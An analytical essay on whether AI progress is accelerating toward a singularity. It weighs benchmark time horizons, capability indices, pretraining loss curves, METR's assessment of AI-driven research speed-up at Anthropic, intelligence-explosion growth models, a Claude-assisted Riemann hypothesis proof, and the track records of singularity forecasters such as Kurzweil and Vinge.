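Time horizons have accelerated in the strict sense, because their doubling time has shortened. The 196-day figure includes the recent fast years, so growth before 2024 was slower than that figure suggests. But the 89-day figure may overstate the current pace. In June 2026, Anthropic gave a doubling time of about four months.

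The test is running out of hard tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still very few for measuring a model that can do most of them. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable, and when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could give only "at least 16 hours". Since then, it has been impossible to tell from the horizons whether their growth is speeding up, steady or slowing.

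The other difficulty is that a model's horizon can grow hyperbolically even if the model improves by the same amount every year. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work. Its 50% horizon is then 0.693 divided by that rate. If developers cut the rate by 0.2 mistakes per hour every year, it falls from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the horizon rises from 0.7 hours to 0.9, 1.2, 1.7 and 3.5. A year later the rate is zero and the horizon is infinite.

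Real models do not make mistakes at an exactly constant rate. If they did, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours. Models evidently fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, so someone who needs reliable work can use them only for much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests.

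### Index points and saturated tests

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical method from school examinations that jointly estimates how able each model is and how hard each test is. On a given test, each extra point on the index multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor.

The best score on Epoch AI's scale rose from 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro a year later, or about 15 points a year. The rise is close to a straight line on a chart, but that doesn't show whether ability is accelerating, because the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set GPT-5's score at exactly 150. A gain of 15 points is 10% of 150, but it would be 30% if Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 50 and kept the same spacing. In either case the percentage would shrink every year.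 Converting the points into odds gives exponential growth from the same data. None of these is the true growth rate, because zero points does not mean zero ability.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, so the index shows one increase in pace followed by steady progress. The margins of error are wide enough that smaller changes in pace could be missed. The range for GPT-5.3 Codex is 153.7 to 159.7, which is equivalent to about five months of progress.

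Single tests are worse for this purpose because they have a fixed top mark. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-5 mini scored 4% in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page now lists a best score of 96% by any model. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, GPT-5 mini scored 12% and the best model now scores 100%. Scores like these follow an S-curve however the underlying ability changes. They stay near zero while every problem is too hard, rise steeply as models reach the difficulty chosen for the test, and stop at 100%, so they can't show any improvement beyond that.

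When scores level off near the top of a test, this does not show that AI progress has slowed, and the steep rise beforehand is only weak evidence that it sped up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, explains that people write new tests to distinguish between the models of the time, and developers then improve their models' scores until the tests no longer do so. Most tests that exist at any moment are ones that current models have begun to solve. Combining tests, as Epoch AI does, reduces this problem only while enough hard tests remain.

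### OpenAI's pretraining curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that its researchers had used for years. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, called a token, across a huge body of writing. They then train the model further on particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen.

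In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. Their log perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

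Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This is the sharpest acceleration in any recent AI series, but it does not mean that AI progress as a whole became seven times as fast.

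The loss doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 to 155. OpenAI was improving its models mainly through later training, especially training in step-by-step reasoning. The slow first segment of the curve therefore reflects the neglect of pretraining, and much of the contrast comes from comparing recent progress with that slow period.

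gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an explanation that needs no automated research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The president of OpenAI had described the model released around the turning point in much these terms. This is the simplest account of the break, and it predicts that the fast phase will end when the backlog does. OpenAI's own explanation is close to it. Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has made meaningful design contributions to the newest models.

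The shape of the curve is also uncertain. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the sample of text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.5, and 71% if it is 0.7.

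In December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he stresses that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a large part of what models can do.

### The condition for an intelligence explosion

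Good's intelligence explosion depends on whether better AI produces still better AI faster than the problems get harder. The idea-production equation turns this into a condition on its two exponents. Let A be the quality of AI software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Once AI does all the research, effort S therefore rises in proportion to A, and

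dA/dt = constant · A^(l+f)

As before, l stands for the returns to research effort and f for the effect of existing knowledge. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−l−f) times as long as the previous one, so growth speeds up only if l + f is greater than 1.

The table shows this calculation for two fields, both with returns to effort of l = 0.8 and a first doubling that takes 12 months. They differ only in f, which is 0.5 in the field where earlier results make later ones easier and −0.1 in the field where they make later ones slightly harder.

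| Doubling | Months needed if l + f = 1.3 | Months needed if l + f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.7 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 27.6 |

AI can do all the research in both fields. In the first, infinitely many doublings would fit into 64 months, but in the second, progress still slows down. Automation alone is therefore not enough for an explosion.

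Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, models a more dramatic case, assuming that machine intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the intelligence of whoever designs the machines. While people do the designing, machine intelligence doubles every 18 months, like processor speed. If it starts at a hundredth of the human level, it reaches that level in about ten years. The machines then design their successors, and their intelligence becomes infinite in the model 2.2 years later.

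This assumes that the two exponents sum to 2. It also assumes that a constant human effort produced the historical growth in processor speed. Bloom's group found that this effort rose steeply, so the model greatly overestimates each designer's contribution. Kendiukhov himself shows that if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of machine intelligence, growth is double-exponential and never becomes infinite.

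Estimates of the exponents usually come as the ratio

r = l/(1 − f)

which is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. As long as f is below 1, r is above 1 exactly when l + f is above 1. Bloom's figures imply an r of about 5 for chip density and 0.2 to 0.3 for crop yields. If better chips could do chip research, chip progress would run away, and a similar loop in farming would fade out.

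The estimates for software fall between these and on both sides of 1. The 2024 survey *Estimating Idea Production* estimated roughly 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually complete development records. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, took 1.2 as their central guess and 0.4 to 3.6 as the plausible range. This range includes both a runaway process and one that dies out, so the existing estimates do not settle the question.

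The simple equation leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally to research effort, and the number of experiments stays fixed. Only half of the returns to effort then grow with A, so the sum for the first field in the table falls to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and its growth gradually slows instead of running away. The usual reply is that more efficient software also makes experiments cheaper, so their number rises with A and the sum returns to 1.3. This holds if small experiments are a good guide to large models. If researchers must keep testing at full size, the number of chips limits them again.

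### How much AI already speeds up its own development

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which inspected Anthropic's internal data with the company's permission between August and October 2026. METR had about two and a half full-time staff on the work and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

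That result depends partly on METR's choices in the analysis. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than those of its rivals.

The shape of the rise is also disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and suspected one large jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Mythos models may belong to a new and larger size class, and a one-time jump in size can happen without any change in the pace of research. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A single jump followed by a moderately steeper slope would still mean faster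 progress, but the increase in pace would be smaller.

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. At 80%, AI would add about 0.7 years of progress, measured at the pace before the acceleration, to every year. METR also concluded that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that an account of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That may be a good reason,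 but it leaves the public with only a conclusion and a benchmark chart.

The companies' own figures differ in kind from METR's, and from each other:

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Speed of Anthropic's research with AI, August 2026 | "Not yet" twice as fast | Anthropic |
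| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Productivity of staff who use the best internal model | 12 times that without AI | Anthropic staff, in informal polls and interviews |
| Automated "research intern" | Achieved in September 2026 | OpenAI, by its own measurements |

Anthropic's public statement in August was more definite than its private estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two, considered that more likely too high than too low, and allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*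 (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. So in August, Anthropic had not found a sustained twofold speed-up, but its estimate was close enough to two that the difference depended on judgement.

The twelvefold figure comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which also reports that it was twice what staff had reported with an earlier model. It is consistent with a doubled overall pace. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take half as long. That 45% would then take up nine tenths of the time, so even if AI did the rest instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only from 2 to 2.2.

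The twelvefold figure may be wrong. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people have probably not become better at judging their own speed.

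OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building a research intern. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But by OpenAI's own figures, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took an agent four to eight hours. The company aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

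These numbers don't give the two exponents, which can't be estimated without knowing both how much AI has increased effective research effort and how much faster progress has become. If effort had risen twelvefold and the pace had only doubled, l would be about 0.28, and runaway growth would need an f above 0.72. If effort had only tripled for the same doubling in pace, l would be about 0.63, and runaway growth would need an f above 0.37. The material Anthropic withheld includes the evidence that could narrow this down.

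METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* extrapolates naively from the report to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, in less than a year. The data support a rise in pace over a single year, but so far they would look the same if the pace had doubled once and then stayed at the new rate.

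### The Riemann proof

AI has already changed what researchers can do in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* also reported a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge later called that figure a joke.

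The main claim has held up well. Lean can confirm that an argument proves a given statement, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's statement to the version in Lean's shared library, and that separate programs then validated the proof. The Lean community expressed "full confidence" in the proof in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). An error in the checker is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, because programmers have written its core in several languages and can compare the results, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Within a week, Alpöge's colleagues had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines,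 and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo had checked the shorter version.

No person fully understands the proof yet. A 265-page account for human readers still has gaps, and as of early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize.

The proof is important for the kind of work it involved, though it gives no growth rate, and adding it to a list of milestones would bring back all the problems of Kurzweil's chart. Alpöge chose a promising approach, based on a 1969 proof of a similar statement, and credits Claude with the crucial steps. Pachocki reasons from similar results at OpenAI that an equally sudden change is plausible in AI research, perhaps as soon as 2027. But mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, while AI researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. Pachocki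 acknowledges this but replies that simple insights in AI have gone unnoticed for years. That supports a burst of discoveries lasting until AI has found the overlooked insights, but an explosion would need new ones to keep coming.

### Chips, power and decisions

Even a perfect AI researcher would need data centres to run in. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the richest AI companies still need time to build data centres large enough for exponential growth. Local opposition adds to the delay. New York state imposed a year-long moratorium on very large new data centres in the summer of 2026, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. Better AI can improve the design of a power station but does much less to speed up permits and construction.

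Companies cannot simply move their effort into later training, either. Epoch AI explains that scaling up the later stages takes repeated testing, which uses time and chips, and a large amount of good training data, which people need time to design and collect. It says GPT-5 used less training compute than the model before it because OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, chose to do as much as it could on a smaller model.

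People may also decide to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit would be one of Chalmers's "defeaters" and would stop an explosion whatever the exponents are.

### From the frontier to the firm

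AI's results on test tasks are also ahead of what it does in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons from test tasks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Test tasks need a clear right answer that a computer can score, so they leave out much of the mess of real projects. On OpenAI's real work, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. This weakens any forecast that treats a horizon of sixteen test hours as two days of independent work, though it doesn't refute METR's measurements, which describe its own tasks.

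Revenue is evidence that customers want the products, and its growth rate has been rising. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026 to date. Todd attributes much of this acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has grown tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. For example, if one company starts with 9 units of revenue and triples every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, the total grows 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold, even though each company's growth rate is constant. Hanson proposed the same mechanism for the jumps between growth eras. It can speed up the total only until the faster company dominates it.

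Firms are adopting AI at an ordinary speed. The share of US firms that use it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. That is about six percentage points a year, compared with nearly eight for television in American homes in the 1950s.

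Wider use of AI does not automatically raise output. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In software, where AI is strongest, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code had become much faster, but the other work needed to turn it into a product people want had not.

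## Dated singularity forecasts and how they have fared

Since 1950, people have forecast dates for the arrival of intelligent machines, and some of those dates have passed. Von Foerster, Modis, Korotayev and Roodman derived their dates from curves of population, milestones and output. The forecasts in this table rely more on judgement about what machines will be able to do.

| Forecaster | When made | Date given | Event | What would settle it |
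|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | About 2000 | A computer passes for human 30% of the time after five minutes of typed conversation | Running the test |
| Good | 1965 | By 2000, more likely than not | A machine better than any person at all intellectual work | A machine that beats the best specialists in every field |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence, in machines or in enhanced people | A mind clearly beyond the human range |
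| Kurzweil | Before 2005, kept in 2024 | 2029 | Computers reach human intelligence | A long conversation test |
| Kurzweil | 2005, kept in 2024 | 2045 | People merge with machines and become far more intelligent | People whose implants greatly extend their thinking |
| Elon Musk | January 2026 | 2026 | "Singularity", undefined | Nothing, without a definition |
| Sam Altman | July 2026 | Already begun | "Singularity", which reporters defined in different ways | Depends on the definition |

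Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early. In a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked to a person and a program for five minutes, then judged which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Good's machine did not exist in 2000 and still does not.

Vinge's forecast is still open. He gave fixed years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year promises for thirty years. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), an annotated reprint of his essay, includes a 2003 note in which he still found the range reasonable. He also described what failure would look like, which few forecasters do. Hardware might stop improving, or programmers might never learn to organise it, so that each tenfold increase in computing power added only the same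 fixed amount of usefulness. Hardware has kept improving, but the software failure is hard to test for because usefulness has no natural unit.

What would count as success is less clear. One of Vinge's routes was a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman. In 1993, he thought that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Alpöge and Claude met his condition on a generous reading when they proved the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has yet met it on a strict reading, which requires a mind that surpasses people generally.

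### Four events with one name

Forecasters and journalists use "singularity" for at least four events:

- Machines become more intelligent than people.
- AI improves itself, with each version building a better one.
- People merge with machines.
- Change becomes too fast to predict or control.

Each could happen without the others. AI could speed up its own development while still being worse than people at many things, and machines could overtake people who never merge with them. A writer for the opinion site Fair Observer expects the latter, with human intelligence "locked in its biological prison" while AI pulls away. Kurzweil also uses the word "singularity", but for people escaping their biological limits.

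### The declarations of 2026

According to Fair Observer, Musk posted in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity". Nobody can check this at the end of the year, because he did not specify an event.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcast *Relentless* in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity". News outlets defined the term differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) defined it as progress that people can no longer reliably predict or control. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* added that AI must first surpass human intelligence. Altman had predicted a year earlier that AI would do so by 2030, and he did not say in July that it already had.

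His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* explains the remark better, arguing that humanity had already passed the "event horizon" and that the transformation would be gradual. Vinge called a gradual transition, lasting decades or longer, a "soft takeoff", and one lasting a few hundred hours a "hard takeoff". A soft takeoff has no obvious first day, so no single observation can show whether it has begun.

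Khaleej Times objects that Altman's words do not confirm that OpenAI has built general AI or a system that can improve itself endlessly. It cites researchers who say current models still depend on objectives, computers and training methods that people provide. This is a strong objection if Altman meant self-improvement without people, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR's work at Anthropic supports that weaker claim.

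Other objections are less informative. Critics accused Altman of selling both hype and fear, according to IBTimes UK. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but that doesn't make it false. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the year. That outcome depends on what the company chooses to say as well as what it builds.

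### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045 deserve more weight if his earlier ones came true. His 1999 book made short, checkable predictions about life in 2009 and 2019.

Kurzweil scored his predictions for 2009 himself, twice. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that in early 2010 he counted 108 predictions and rated 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. In October, Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 127 of them that way. "Essentially correct" meant that the prediction would come true within a few years.

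Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to do the scoring instead. *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* describes his method:

1. He split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order, so that nobody could pick out the hits or the misses.
2. He gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011.
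3. The volunteers rated each statement on a five-point scale from true to false. He told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous, and not to mark statements down for being obvious.

Nine volunteers made 531 ratings. A second group, who could choose which statements to rate, scored almost the same list. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 with 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 ratings. The table combines his results from *Assessing Kurzweil* and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* with Kurzweil's own.

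| Predictions for | Scored by | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

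Most of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers probably comes from wording rather than timing, because the volunteers had already allowed two extra years. For example, he counted his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also counted three-dimensional chips as common, although he quoted a forecast that the newest type would have only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

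John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, argued in IEEE Spectrum that most of Kurzweil's predictions have "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable". His best example is Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. The prediction was false if taken literally. If it meant that small devices would take over many of the functions of computers, it forecast nothing new, because people could already buy BlackBerrys and other smartphones in 2005.

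Kurzweil replied that critics pick out his few failures and ignore the rest. One critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones out of 147. His complaint was fair for short lists of errors, but it doesn't apply to Armstrong's volunteers, who worked through statements in random order.

The outside scores also have a weakness, because they depend on how the scorer divides the text into statements. All the volunteers agreed that five of the 2019 statements were false, and all five concerned virtual reality or lifelike remote presence, so one mistaken idea counted against Kurzweil several times. Dividing the text could also help him. He predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which gave him one miss and one easy hit.

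The percentages also don't measure skill, because nobody scored a comparable set of predictions by someone else. Armstrong's rules would count "Computers will get faster" as a success. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers judged most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", and suspected that most people's 1999 predictions for 2019 would have been much worse.

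### Which predictions did well

A reader who commented on Armstrong's 2009 results thought that Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology, and even more so for 2019. Speech recognition, live captions, translation apps and widely used neural networks all arrived, some of them only shortly before 2019, but carbon nanotube computer chips did not. IEEE Spectrum also lists self-driving cars on intelligent highways and sharp reductions in cancer among the predictions that had not come true by 2009. Kurzweil had also expected the US economy to grow continuously until 2019, but it shrank in 2008 and 2009.

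This pattern is encouraging for his 2029 forecast, which is mainly about software. He has a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. The rules require a computer to pass as human in two-hour interviews, which makes it the most precisely defined forecast in the table. In 2010 Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered the timetable highly unrealistic. The timetable looks much more reasonable now, although Kurzweil expected researchers to achieve this by reverse-engineering the human brain, and today's language models learned mainly from text.

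Kurzweil's 2045 forecast depends on hardware inside the human body, which combines the two areas where his record is weakest. The results for his 2009 predictions could mean that he is about ten years early, or that the world is changing half as fast as he expects. Scoring his predictions for 2019 again in 2029 and 2039 would help show which explanation is right.

### Do forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes?

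Sceptics often suspect that people predict the singularity will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. The MIT researcher Pattie Maes had looked at people who publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers, and found that their dates matched the years in which they would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept her data.

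Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 95 predictions made since 1950. Of the 55 for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted waiting time for AI.

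These results are good evidence against the law for human-level AI. AI Impacts points out that it might still hold for mind uploading or the singularity, because those could save the forecaster's life and human-level AI might not. Kurzweil is an unclear case. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, but he has co-written two books on health, so he may hope to live that long.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that about a third of expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years off is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away to avoid embarrassment, though the data can't show that this was the forecasters' motive.

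They had expected experts to do badly, because forecasters learn from quick feedback and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI. They also distinguished progress that needs steady work from progress that needs new insights, and argued that the second kind is much harder to predict. Their example of the second kind was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought in 2012 was probably not close, given the problem's long history, but which Alpöge announced in 2026.

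### What groups of forecasters expect now

Pooling many forecasts cancels out some individual errors but not shared ones. The best-known groups give very different dates, largely because they answer different questions.

| Group | When asked | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures (Daniel Kokotajlo) | April 2026 | An AI company would sooner lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |
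| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a conversation test, an exam in school mathematics, a language puzzle and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour conversation test, does well on knowledge and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
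| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The institute's dates come from its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and assume that AGI arrives this century. Its experts gave that an 80% chance, so they put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%. The dates in the table don't contradict one another, since replacing programmers is much easier than outperforming leading professionals in every office job.

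Small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. AI Impacts also asked the researchers it surveyed when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds close to doing every task. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. Answers that depend so much on wording are weak evidence about any particular year.

Most of these forecasts have moved earlier, though not steadily:

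- **AI Impacts.** The median for every task was 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 a year later.
- **Forecasting Research Institute.** In a 2022 tournament with a different definition of AGI, superforecasters gave a 21% chance by 2050. If they now share the experts' 80% for this century, their 2047 median implies about 40% by that year.
- **Metaculus.** The expected date for the first general AI system was about fifty years away in 2020, but about 2031 by the end of 2024. It has since slipped back by a year or so.
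- **AI Futures.** The group's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had superhuman programmers arriving in early 2027. Kokotajlo's median later moved to late 2029 and then back to mid-2028.

Surveys of experts still give dates 21 to 24 years after the experts were asked, which is inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala found for failed predictions, while the Metaculus and AI Futures forecasts fall outside it. Forecasters also get much more feedback than they did in 2012, because new models come out every few months. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect earlier dates than the experts give, but it doesn't show how much earlier, because benchmark scores have improved faster than AI's performance in ordinary work.

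### From a date for AI to a date for people

The events in the table of group forecasts are all defined by comparing machines with people as they are now, so none of them requires humans to change. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out mainly physical jobs, so a system that met it might design a brain implant but be unable to perform the surgery to insert it.

Only Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 requires enhanced people, though Vinge's allows for them. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, Kurzweil expects brain–computer interfaces to bring artificial components into people's decisions in the 2030s. Tiny robots would then enter the brain through its blood vessels, and people would become a million times more intelligent by 2045. Mediafax notes that nobody has demonstrated any such capability.

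A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, or roughly one a year between 2024 and 2045. In 2001 Kurzweil reported the same pace for computing power per dollar. He is therefore applying the growth rate of computers to human minds, which assumes that a brain can make full use of any computer attached to it. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far faster than its owner, but it doesn't make the owner proportionally more intelligent.

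In 1993 Vinge similarly expected enhancing people to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in human beings. Since then AI has advanced much faster than human enhancement.

If capable AI arrives early, human enhancement this century becomes more likely, since AI could speed up medical research. But finding out whether a change to a baby's brain is safe in adulthood would still take about twenty years, however good the design, because the child would have to grow up first. Cheap and capable AI could also make people less interested in enhancement, because few would accept brain surgery to gain an ability they could get from a phone.

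## What would make humans a different species

If people merged with machines in 2045, as Kurzweil expects, whether biologists called them a new species would depend on which definition of species they used. Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions, and four of them cover most of what writers on technology seem to mean when they predict a new human species.

### Four definitions

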